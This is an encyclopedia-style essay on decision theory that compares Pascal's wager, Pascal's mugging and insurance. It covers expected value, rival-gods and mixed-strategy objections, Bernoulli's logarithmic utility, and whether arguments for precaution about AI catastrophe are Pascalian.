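# Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and ordinary insurance against catastrophe

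## Three arguments for acting on a possible catastrophe

Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and ordinary insurance are three forms of argument for giving something up now because something enormous may happen later. The wager comes from notes by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), who offered it as a reason to believe in God. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), named the mugging in *Pascal's Mugging*. He feared that a machine built to weigh every possibility would give way to an absurd threat. Insurance is a centuries-old commercial practice. All three depend on multiplying the size of the stakes by their probability, yet most people buy insurance, few would pay the mugger, and philosophers still dispute the wager.

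Pascal's wager now comes up regularly in disputes over catastrophe from AI. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), described the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's case for precaution as an AI version of the wager. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* takes the opposite view. Judging between them requires knowing how the three arguments differ, and that takes a little decision theory, the formal study of choice.

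### Credence, utility and expected value

A credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person gives a claim. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not. Two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences.

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the person choosing. It need not rise in proportion to money or lives. For example, a second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first did. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

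The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the calculation with a coin. A game costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Staying out has an expected value of zero. The standard rule of decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected value, so the player should play. If the prize drops to $2, the expected value of playing falls to zero, and the two choices are equally good under the rule.

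The 50-cent gain is an average over many tosses of the coin, and no single toss yields that amount. The rule is therefore easy to defend when the same sort of bet is repeated many times. It needs a different defence for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and much of the trouble with the wager and the mugging comes from that need.

### The three arguments

Ordinary insurance here means paying a limited amount to reduce or cover a loss whose size and probability people can estimate independently of whoever asks for the money. It includes preventive measures, such as sprinkler systems, as well as fire policies. For most household risks, prevention and insurance policies can partly replace each other. For human extinction, only prevention is possible, because no one would survive to receive compensation.

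Pascal's wager is the argument that an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost at any positive probability. *Pascal's Wager*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, compares it to a lottery ticket, which can be worth buying at poor odds if the prize is big enough. If the prize is infinite, the ticket's expected value is infinite however poor the odds. The believer gives up a finite amount of worldly pleasure for a chance at eternal happiness. The argument is about what a person should do and offers no evidence on whether God exists.

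In Pascal's mugging, a finite but arbitrarily large promise or threat outweighs its own implausibility in an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) recasts the case as a dialogue with promises in place of threats. Its mugger says that his powers are "strictly finite", so his victim cannot reject the offer by raising doubts about infinity.

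### The same cut applied to all three

Suppose a homeowner faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, and $50 of insurance removes the risk entirely. The expected loss is $100, so the insurance is worth buying. In Pascal's mugging, a mugger asks for something worth 10 units of utility and promises 10¹⁷ units in return. If the victim gives the promise a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being kept, the expected gain is 100 units, ten times what the victim would give up. Pascal's wager compares a finite sacrifice of any size with an infinite reward that has some positive probability *p*.

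Now cut every probability to a thousandth of what it was.

| | Price | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $50 | 1/10,000 × $1,000,000 = $100 | 1/10,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $0.10 |
| Mugging, same promise | 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁷ = 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 0.1 |
| Mugging, promise raised | 10 | – | 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁰ = 100 |
| Wager | any finite cost | *p* × ∞ = ∞ | *p*/1000 × ∞ = ∞ |

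The insurance now costs 500 times the expected loss, which makes it a bad buy. People averse to risk will pay more than the expected loss, but seldom 500 times more. The homeowner cannot make the insurance worth buying by declaring that the house is worth a billion dollars, but the mugger can easily promise more. If he multiplies his promise by a thousand, the expected gain returns to 100. The wager's expected gain is still infinite, because a thousandth of a positive number is still positive, and any positive number times infinity is infinity under the usual rules for arithmetic with infinity.

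The mugger overlooks that his victim may trust him less the more he promises. If credence falls a thousandfold each time the promise grows a thousandfold, a bigger promise doesn't raise the offer's expected value. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal argues this way at first, doubting that the man even owns 20,000 livres. Yudkowsky worried that credence may not fall fast enough. A few extra symbols can describe an unimaginably larger promise, and it is hard to see why they should make the story correspondingly less believable.

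### Five questions

The comparison yields five questions to put to any argument of this kind.

1. Who or what fixes the size of the stakes?
2. Does the advice survive a large fall in the probability?
3. Where does the probability come from, and can evidence move it?
4. Do equal and opposite possibilities cancel it?
5. Is the cost limited?

The three arguments differ in who sets the stakes. In ordinary insurance, an independent surveyor can value the house and gains nothing if the owner buys a policy. In the wager, religious doctrine fixes the reward before anyone mentions a probability. In the mugging, the person who wants the money also names the prize. Bostrom's mugger first asks how little his victim believes him, so he can make the prize as large as he needs. Some cases fall in between. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible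 facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. His request still looks like a mugging, although he has not invented the stakes.

Every ordinary bargain has a break-even probability, which is the cost divided by the stakes. For the fire policy it is $50 divided by $1 million, or 1 in 20,000. For the mugger's opening offer it is 10⁻¹⁶, and it drops each time he raises the promise. The wager has no break-even point, because its argument applies at any positive probability. An argument isn't flawed just because it still holds after the probability is cut a thousandfold. If the homeowner's risk had been 1 in 10, the cut would have brought it to 1 in 10,000, and $50 would still have been a good price because the risk started so far above the break-even point. Advice should arouse suspicion if no discovery about the probability could reverse it, short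 of proof that the thing is impossible.

The arguments also differ in the evidence behind their probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a fire by counting past fires. Bostrom's Pascal comes up with his figure of one in 10 quadrillion when questioned, and nothing he could observe that evening would show that the right figure was a thousand times smaller. Brennan thinks that people reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, but experiments, accidents and arguments can all raise or lower an estimate, which gives us more to go on than Pascal has.

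An old objection to the wager is that some other god might reward the opposite conduct, which would cancel the expected gain from belief. Yudkowsky's example is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. The mugger's victim can likewise imagine a being who rewards people for keeping their wallets. But it is hard to show that such possibilities cancel exactly, and with stakes this large, any remaining difference, however small, determines the choice. The objection doesn't apply to a smoke alarm, because nobody has reason to think it as likely to start a fire as to warn of one. Safety measures do sometimes backfire, and where they might, one has to subtract the probability of doing harm from the probability of doing good.

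An insurance premium is a known sum, and the policyholder can stop paying it. The mugger takes one wallet tonight but could come back tomorrow with the same story. The wager would justify any finite sacrifice, up to a whole life. In Pluralistic, Doctorow presses this point against the case for precaution about AI, asking "how do you know when you've lost?" and citing more than $1.4 trillion already spent without producing a superhuman machine. But that money went into building AI, whereas Bengio was arguing for measures against its dangers, so the objection applies mainly to the builders' own gamble. The question is still fair to ask of Bengio's side, since anyone who recommends precaution should be able to say what it will cost and what findings would justify spending less.

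### Large stakes and small probabilities in ordinary life

People often call an argument "Pascalian" because of a single feature. In 2009 Yudkowsky complained about listeners who said "Pascal's wager" as soon as they heard of a very large payoff. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. An advocate says that it might add a thousand years of life, and a sceptic treats the claim as another Pascal's wager without asking whether the probability really is tiny or whether opposite payoffs balance it. Yudkowsky thinks neuroscience alone gives cryonics a substantial probability. One can doubt that and still accept the general point that the reasons for believing in a possibility should hold up when one ignores the payoff.

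A reader replied beneath the post that the sceptic had merely asked a reasonable question. An advocate who talks up the size of the prize without giving a probability or discussing the downsides has left out what Pascal's critics always wanted to see. The reply seems right, though asking "Isn't that Pascal's wager?" is only a good way to request numbers and can't replace them.

A small probability alone doesn't make an argument a Pascal's mugging either. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry by the effective altruism community, requires both very high stakes and very small probabilities, and notes that people sometimes misapply the term to high stakes alone. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold. Probabilities at or above it don't raise the worry, because people routinely guard against risks that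 remote and consider it prudent. For example, a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours, but airliners carry a second engine. Lewis puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at less than one in a million per flight, yet pilots still rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off.

On this view, if a risk is a thousand times smaller, a project to address it is a thousand times less promising, other things being equal. The project may then lose to better ones in an ordinary numerical comparison. Lewis leaves open the possibility that a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ calls for a different approach.

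Any fixed threshold also has the problem that people can divide a risk into parts small enough to fall below it. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about 8 chances in a million of serious injury. Someone who crossed that way every day for 70 years would face a chance of nearly one in five. If we ignored the risk of each crossing as negligible, we would therefore ignore the risk of a habit that any sensible person wants to avoid.

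In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people call an argument a Pascal's wager when its conclusion would require them to change their lives. He has never heard anyone apply the label to the worry that the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear. He also observes that if every risk below even odds were negligible, Russian roulette would be safe with enough chambers in the gun.

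### Three places where a small probability can enter

Each argument so far has involved one probability, but arguments about AI usually involve three. The chance of catastrophe is the probability that the disaster happens if nobody does more to prevent it. The chance of making a difference is the probability that a given action prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. The chance of a vast future is the probability that survival leads to astronomically many future lives. People who confuse these end up arguing about different probabilities, with one side defending a large one and the other attacking a small one.

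If the action cannot make things worse, the sum looks like this:

expected lives saved = *D* × (*L* + *V* × *N*)

Here *D* is the chance of making a difference, *L* the number of people alive now, *V* the chance of a vast future and *N* the number of lives such a future would hold. The chance of catastrophe does not appear, but *D* cannot exceed it, because an action can avert a catastrophe only if it would otherwise have happened.

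An invented example shows how differently the terms behave. A catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, so it is not improbable, and one person's career has a one in a billion chance overall of averting it. With 8 billion people alive, the career saves 8 lives in expectation, which is substantial but not enough to outweigh every other use of the person's time. If there is also a one in a million chance that survival leads to 10²⁴ future lives, the expected number rises to about a billion. If that chance is a thousand times smaller, the number falls to a million, but assuming a future a thousand times bigger brings it back to a billion.

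The argument for reducing extinction risk does not have to count future people. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That figure is a tenth of a percentage point multiplied by the world's present population, so it excludes anyone not yet born. The argument depends mainly on whether mathematicians could achieve such a reduction.

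The replies to Brennan's essay show the confusion. Brennan had asked people in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was within a decade, heard answers like 10%, 20% and 50%, and concluded that such numbers are not Pascalian. This is plainly correct as a claim about the chance of catastrophe. But two readers interpreted the comparison to Pascal's wager in ways that are compatible with a 10% chance of extinction. One answered that critics who make the comparison mean the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. The other, commenting on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* at Brennan's own site, took it to mean that a typical person's influence on the risk is vanishingly small.

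An April 2026 post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to separate the chance of making a difference from the chance of catastrophe, or "p(doom)" in slang. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet, and says this cannot be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50%. The offer is still worthless, since the stranger almost certainly cannot do what he claims. A commenter on the post objected that people who cite a high chance of catastrophe are usually talking about what a society should do, and that a society, unlike the man with the wallet, may well be able to change the outcome. Even if a legislature and a graduate choosing a career agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, their chances of making a difference can differ by many orders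 of magnitude.

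## Pascal's wager: infinite reward at any positive probability

Pascal died in 1662 without finishing his planned book in defence of Christianity. The notes he left were published in 1670 as the *Pensées*, or "Thoughts". The wager is in a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing". The philosopher Ian Hacking, who analysed its logic in 1972, described two sheets covered with writing in every direction and full of corrections. Scholars still disagree about how some passages fit together. They also disagree about whether the wager works, partly because the fragment contains more than one version of the argument.

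### What Pascal tells the unbeliever

Pascal addresses a reader who cannot believe and who would not be helped by more proofs of God's existence. He argues that if God exists, God is infinite, without parts or limits, and has nothing in common with us that we could reason from. "Reason can decide nothing here," he writes, and he compares the question to a coin that will come down heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance.

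Pascal argues that nobody can decline to bet: "you must wager. It is not optional." Someone who puts off the decision lives as an unbeliever in the meantime, and Pascal counts that as a bet against God. Since evidence cannot settle whether God exists, he asks what a person stands to gain or lose by each choice. Earlier writers, including the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, had also recommended religion as the prudent choice. Pascal's novelty was to treat the choice as a gambling problem and calculate the answer.

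The unbeliever then complains that he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as believers do, by taking holy water, having masses said and weakening the passions that stand in the way of faith. Belief should follow from the habit. Pascal admits that the practice "will deaden your acuteness", though the French, *vous abêtira*, is blunter and literally means "will make you a beast". Wagering for God therefore means taking up a way of life, which a person with no faith can begin at will, and keeping to it until death.

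This advice has always repelled some readers. The psychologist and philosopher William James suspected that God might not reward people who sought faith for such mercenary reasons. The mathematician William Clifford argued in 1877 that believing on insufficient evidence harms society by making people credulous. *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers, 2019) proposes including such worries in the calculation. The wagerer multiplies the reward by the probability that the attempt at conversion will succeed, and subtracts a penalty for breaking a moral or intellectual rule. Either correction could change the decision if the reward were finite, but not if it is infinite, as in Pascal's wager.

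### Hacking's three arguments

Hacking found three arguments in the fragment, which differ mainly in what they assume about the probability that God exists.

He called the first an argument from dominance. If God exists, the believer gains everything and the unbeliever ends in misery. If God does not exist, the two end up equally well off. Betting on God can therefore turn out better than betting against him and can never turn out worse. The argument uses no probabilities, but it requires that the reader has not ruled God out completely, since a prize that certainly does not exist is no reason to do anything. It also assumes that believing requires no sacrifice. Pascal's imaginary opponent objects to this: "I may perhaps wager too much." If there is no God, the believer has given up pleasures and time for nothing, and the unbeliever is better off.

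The second argument, from expectation, allows for that cost. Pascal supposes that the chances are even and that the gambler stakes one life. A prize of two lives has an expected value of 1/2 × 2, or one life, which equals the stake, so either choice is reasonable. With three lives to win, the expected value is one and a half lives, and refusing would be foolish. The real prize is an eternity of happiness, so the case for playing is overwhelming. The argument depends on an infinite reward, the rule of maximising expected value and a probability of one half. Hacking called the last of these "a monstrous premiss". Our inability to settle a question does not make the odds even. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning is usually far below 50%.

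Pascal's third argument drops the even odds and requires only "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". Hacking named this the argument from dominating expectation, and it is what philosophers now usually mean by Pascal's wager. Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the choice in a table like this one, where *a*, *b* and *c* can be any finite numbers.

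| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* |

The argument has three premises:

1. The table gives the right values.
2. A rational person gives God's existence some positive probability *p*, and *p* is not infinitely small.
3. A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value.

Wagering for God has an expected value of *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is infinite. Wagering against God has an expected value of *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is finite. The first is larger for any positive *p*, so a rational person wagers for God.

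Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* lists the conditions for a dominating expectation, and one is that a believer who turns out to be wrong does at least as well as anyone who chose differently. With a finite prize, that condition is essential. If belief leaves a person worse off when God does not exist, a small enough *p* makes the bet a bad one. An infinite prize makes the condition unnecessary. Even if belief ruins a person's earthly life, so that *a* is far below *c*, the sum is still infinite.

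Near the end of the fragment, Pascal promises that the convert will be faithful, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and will "gain in this life" as well. Hájek counts this as a fourth wager. If the promise were true, everyone would have a reason to take up religion even if God could not possibly exist, and the preceding arithmetic would be unnecessary. But the argument would then depend on whether religious people live better lives, an ordinary question about human happiness.

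### Rival gods

In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot made the best-known objection to the wager: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal's table has one column for the God of the Catholics and one for everything else. If reason can decide nothing, the second column should include other gods who reward their own followers. The same argument then supports Islam as strongly as Catholicism, and nobody can follow both. In 1966 the philosopher James Cargile showed how easy it is to add more gods. For every real number, one can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number above all else and favours people who share that preference.

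Expected values can become undefined if these gods also punish. Jackson and Rogers consider a Christian God who sends Muslims to an infinite hell and a Muslim God who does the same to Christians. The expected value of either faith is then positive infinity plus negative infinity, which is undefined. If these are the only possible gods, the atheist seems to do worse, since he risks both hells and has no chance of heaven. The philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined unknown laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Someone who gives this any positive probability has an undefined sum for atheism too, and so cannot rank any of the choices.

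Only some rival gods undermine the wager. A god who offers his followers a very long feast makes no difference, because the feast is finite. But if a forgiving god might admit everyone to heaven, atheism also has infinite expected value, and the wager no longer gives anyone a reason to prefer belief.

Defenders usually answer that the rivals are less likely. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish ones because no tradition stands behind them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that a perfect being is the simplest hypothesis and therefore the most probable. James Franklin argues that the wager's original audience, the "men of the world" of Paris in 1660, took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that the same men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the gods of Greece and Rome, and could easily have imagined more.

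One can reasonably think some gods are more likely to exist than others, but in Pascal's calculation a 30% chance of infinite happiness has the same expected value as a 0.1% chance. His defenders therefore need to add a rule if they want to choose between gods based on how probable each one is.

### Hájek's coin

Antony Duff noticed in 1986 that the same feature creates a problem even if there is only one possible god, and Hájek developed the point in 2003. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, intending to wager for God if it lands heads and against him if it lands tails. The toss has a 1/2 chance of leading to an act of infinite expected value, so its own expected value is 1/2 × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite. By Pascal's rule, the toss is therefore as good as wagering for God outright.

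Decision theorists call the coin toss a mixed strategy, because it leaves the choice between two acts to chance. The odds need not be even. A person could resolve to wager for God only if a lottery ticket wins, and the expected value would still be infinite. Hájek argues that the problem extends to almost anything one might do. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. The same is true of someone who tries hard to avoid faith, because the attempt may fail.

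Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Under the third premise, one should choose the act with the highest expected value, but countless acts tie for the highest. This criticism was new. Hacking and J. L. Mackie had both rejected the wager while conceding that it was valid.

Bradley Monton defended Pascal by arguing that a gambler whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss as before, so he tosses again. If he keeps tossing, the coin will eventually land heads with probability 1, and he will wager for God. Robertson replied that the gambler could instead roll a series of dice with 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on. The chance that none of them produces the required number is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised gambler could throw uncountably many dice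 in a short time, and that we should do what he would end up doing. Their mathematics is sound, but human beings get few throws. Someone who rolls a million-sided die once a year will probably die an unbeliever, and Pascal's premises don't show that he chose badly.

The difficulty also remains for readers who reject Pascal's premises. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a billion that Pascal's table is correct. A billionth of infinity is still infinite, so every act that might lead to faith has infinite expected value for that reader too. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge". Anyone who includes an infinite reward in the calculation at any positive credence can no longer compare ordinary acts, such as eating a hamburger or a salad.

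### Why infinite values upset the rule itself

The usual justification for maximising expected value is a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, finds that an infinite value breaks several of these axioms. One is that, between two gambles with the same good prize and the same poor consolation, we should prefer the one with the better chance of the good prize. If the good prize is infinite and the consolation finite, both gambles have infinite expected value, so Pascal's arithmetic makes us indifferent between them.

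An infinite reward also violates the continuity axiom. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain this with a dial that controls the probability of winning the better of two prizes. If someone prefers a holiday to $1 and $1 to nothing, turning the dial down lowers the chance of winning the holiday rather than nothing, until the gamble is worth exactly $1. If the holiday is replaced with salvation, the gamble is worth infinitely more than $1 at every setting above zero and nothing at zero, so no setting produces the equality that the axiom requires.

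The first premise of the wager therefore undermines the third. Pascal's table contains an infinite value, but the theorem that would justify calculating expected values from it applies only to people whose preferences rule out infinite values. A defender of the wager must either justify the calculation another way or change the values in the table.

### Ways to rank infinite goods

Schlesinger proposed the simplest repair, which is to choose the act most likely to obtain the infinite good when several acts have infinite expected value. Jackson and Rogers support this with a choice between two equally pleasant and endless heavens. One offers a 0.000001 chance of admission and the other a 0.999999 chance, and failure in either case means annihilation. Nobody would be indifferent between the two. With Schlesinger's principle added, wagering outright is better than tossing a coin, and a Catholic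 can answer the imam by arguing that Catholicism is more probable.

Bartha agrees that the choice between the heavens is obvious, but he thinks the principle looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a general theory of preference. *Life after death for Pascal's Wager?* describes a shortcut from the philosopher Amanda Askell. Any credence that a better chance of heaven is worth more, however small, will break the tie, because the opposing view is indifferent between the options. This is neat, but it lets a slight possibility settle our choice of decision rule, and the wager was suspicious because it let a slight possibility settle everything.

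Jackson and Rogers also offer their own method. They assume a person can feel only a finite amount of pleasure at any moment, so heaven's value is infinite only because heaven never ends. They then calculate each worldview's expected value over longer and longer periods to see how the values compare in the limit. Their fictional chooser, Peter, divides his credence among eight worldviews. He gives atheism 50% and a universalism that sends everyone to heaven 20%. Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism get 3% each, Christianity gets 1%, and two worldviews with long but finite afterlives share the rest. After a century, atheism leads. After 10,000 years the two long afterlives are ahead, and after 100 trillion years the longer of them leads alone. Islam eventually overtakes them all and stays ahead, because its afterlife is endless, Peter gives it a relatively high credence, and its hell is harsher in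 the example than that of Hinduism or Mormonism.

In the long run, the advantage of following an endless religion over following none is Peter's credence in it multiplied by the gap between its heaven and its hell. Every heaven is worth 10 units a year, while hell is worth −20 in Islam and Christianity and −10 in Hinduism and Mormonism. Islam's advantage is therefore 0.03 × 30, or 0.9 units a year, compared with 0.6 for Hinduism and Mormonism and 0.3 for Christianity. If a discovery lowered Peter's credence in Islam below 2% without changing his credence in the other religions, he should choose a different religion. Evidence therefore matters again, but only for choosing among infinite rewards. If Peter divided his credence in every religion by a million and gave the rest to atheism, the religions would keep the same order and atheism would still come last.

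The method has other problems, some of which Jackson and Rogers acknowledge. Christianity no longer wins automatically, so the result is far from Pascal's own argument. The method also depends on the limit on momentary pleasure. Jackson and Rogers point out that without this limit, a worldview could promise so much bliss per second that it would win at any credence, as in Pascal's mugging. They also have to leave Cargile's invented gods out of the table, which they defend by saying that every decision table leaves out endless possibilities. That defence is fair for a decision about whether to carry an umbrella, where the omitted possibilities would barely change the result. But here each omitted possibility carries an infinite reward, so leaving it out may determine the answer.

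Other repairs replace the symbol ∞ with an infinite number that arithmetic can make larger or smaller. In the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, half of the infinite number ω is smaller than ω, so a coin toss for salvation is worth less than salvation itself. But ω + 1 is larger than ω, so something better than salvation is conceivable. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it", and he thought of salvation as a good that nothing could improve on. Hájek argued that the wager is invalid if both addition and multiplication leave infinity unchanged, and that salvation is no longer the best thing possible if neither does.

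Bartha tries to escape the dilemma by giving up single values altogether. He measures how good one outcome is relative to another, starting from a third that serves as a base point. For finite values the formula is

*U*(*A*, *B*; *Z*) = (*U*(*A*) − *U*(*Z*)) / (*U*(*B*) − *U*(*Z*))

where *A* and *B* are the outcomes under comparison and *Z* is the base point. Bartha treats such ratios as basic, so that they can be infinite even where no single outcome has an infinite value of its own. Measured against a pleasant earthly life, salvation is infinitely better. Measured against certain salvation, with missing it as the base point, a coin toss for salvation is worth one half. The wager then beats every mixed strategy, and adding a dollar to salvation makes no difference. In exchange, Bartha has to give up the continuity axiom and revise the third premise. His theory seems to me the most careful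 of the repairs, but a person has to accept a new decision theory before the old argument goes through.

The last repair makes the reward finite. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's potential audience is finite, so some member of it has the lowest positive credence in God. If that credence is one in a billion and faith requires giving up one lifetime's happiness, a heaven worth more than a billion such lifetimes is enough to persuade everyone. The argument is now valid, ordinary decision theory can handle it, and a coin toss for heaven is worth half as much as heaven. But a sceptic whose credence falls below the break-even probability can now decline the wager. An advocate who responds by increasing the value of heaven is behaving like Pascal's mugger. Michael Rota, who defends a finite wager, avoids this by requiring a much higher credence at the start. He recommends committing to Christianity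 to people whose credence in it is at least one half.

### Evidence short of certainty

Pascal's third argument can apply to testable claims, although critics often connect Pascalian reasoning with untestable ones and Pascal encourages the connection by insisting that reason is helpless. The argument needs a positive credence and an infinite reward, and a testable claim can supply both. Suppose a sect announces that its members will enjoy eternal bliss and that a comet will appear next Tuesday to prove it. If no comet appears, a sensible person's credence collapses, perhaps to one in a billion, but it does not reach zero, because the sect may have been right about heaven and wrong about the date. The advice to join therefore stays the same.

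More evidence against a religion would not defeat the wager. Suppose you start with even odds on the religion, then make ten independent discoveries that are each a thousand times more likely if it is false. Its probability falls to about 1 in 10³⁰, but the wager still favours conversion because no finite amount of such evidence can reduce a positive probability to zero. An untestable claim with finite stakes can be rejected if it is improbable enough. If a neighbour says that an undetectable spirit will slightly improve your day in return for $20, you can give the claim a one in a million chance and keep the money.

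Pascal's third argument applies to everyone except those whose credence in God's existence is exactly zero, since zero times infinity counts as zero. Strict atheists may say their credence is zero, for example because they think the idea of an all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself. Hájek and Jackson find that certainty hard to justify. They compare God's existence to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody today should be completely certain which.

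Untestability may even count against the wager. If we have no evidence either way, perhaps we should leave the probability of God's existence undefined, and then there is nothing to multiply by infinity. Or perhaps our credence is a range, and Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager fails if that range may rationally include zero. Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing therefore fits his first argument, which uses no probabilities, better than his third.

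Some arguments for banning a technology rely on an infinite loss instead of an infinite reward. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised a proposal to ban research on recombinant DNA if there was "even the smallest possibility" that it would produce an unstoppable bacterium. Derek Leben argued in 2020 that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of an infinite loss. This is Pascal's wager in the strict sense, and it has the same problems. Giving up AI might also carry some tiny chance of an infinite loss, for instance by leaving humanity without the means to stop another disaster. Both choices would then have an expected value of minus infinity, so the expected-value rule could not rank them. The rule can rank them if the possible loss is finite, however large, and someone estimates the two probabilities.

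## Paying to prevent disasters: insurance, asteroid defence and pandemic preparedness

Most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or death in a given year, have a probability of 5% or less, as the economist Quiggin observed in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, calls anything in that range "extremely unlikely".

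An insurer has to cover its costs, so it charges more than it expects to pay out, and the average customer loses money. If people simply maximised expected money, nobody would buy a policy.

### Why people pay more than the expected loss

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli answered the puzzle in a Latin paper of 1738, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability, so its expected payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be sensible to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The value of a gamble therefore depends on how useful the money would be to the person taking the gamble.

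Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so an extra ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with 1,000 ducats as for someone with 2,000. Adding up these small gains makes utility proportional to the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

Take a household with $100,000, including its house, and a 1% chance of a fire that would destroy $90,000 of it. The expected loss is $900. The highest premium worth paying is the one that leaves the household with the same expected utility whether it insures or not:

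log(100,000 − premium) = 0.99 × log(100,000) + 0.01 × log(10,000)

In logarithms to base 10, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 4, or 4.99. The number whose logarithm is 4.99 is about 97,724, so the household should pay up to about $2,276, about two and a half times the expected loss. Economists use the term "risk aversion" for this willingness to pay extra for certainty. It shrinks as people get richer relative to the loss. With $1 million, the same household should pay no more than about $943 to insure against the same fire.

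Bernoulli applied the method to a St Petersburg merchant who is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink at that time of year, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it. A deal between the two makes both better off, although one of them will end up with less money than he would have had without it.

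Risk aversion does not make insurance Pascalian. If the chance of the fire falls a thousandfold, to 1 in 100,000, the household's highest acceptable premium falls almost exactly in proportion, to about $2.30, which is still two and a half times the expected loss. But logarithmic utility gives strange results when a loss would take nearly all of the household's wealth, as these premiums for a 1% risk show.

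| What the household would have left | Expected loss | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $900 | $2,276 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $4,501 |
| $1 | $999.99 | $10,875 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | Any sum short of $100,000 |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone with logarithmic utility would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of total ruin, just as Pascal's gambler gives up any finite good for the slightest chance of heaven. Bernoulli avoided this problem by counting a person's ability to earn as wealth, even a beggar's ability to beg. In that sense, he wrote, everyone has some wealth "unless he starves to death". That exception matters much more for a catastrophe that might kill everyone than it did for merchants.

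### Prevention when nobody can pay out

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished buying insurance from two ways of changing the risk itself. A household can lower the probability of a fire, for instance by replacing old wiring, or limit the damage if one starts, for instance by installing sprinklers. They called the first self-protection and the second self-insurance. An insurance policy moves money from the years without a fire to the year with one, without changing the probability of a fire or the damage it does.

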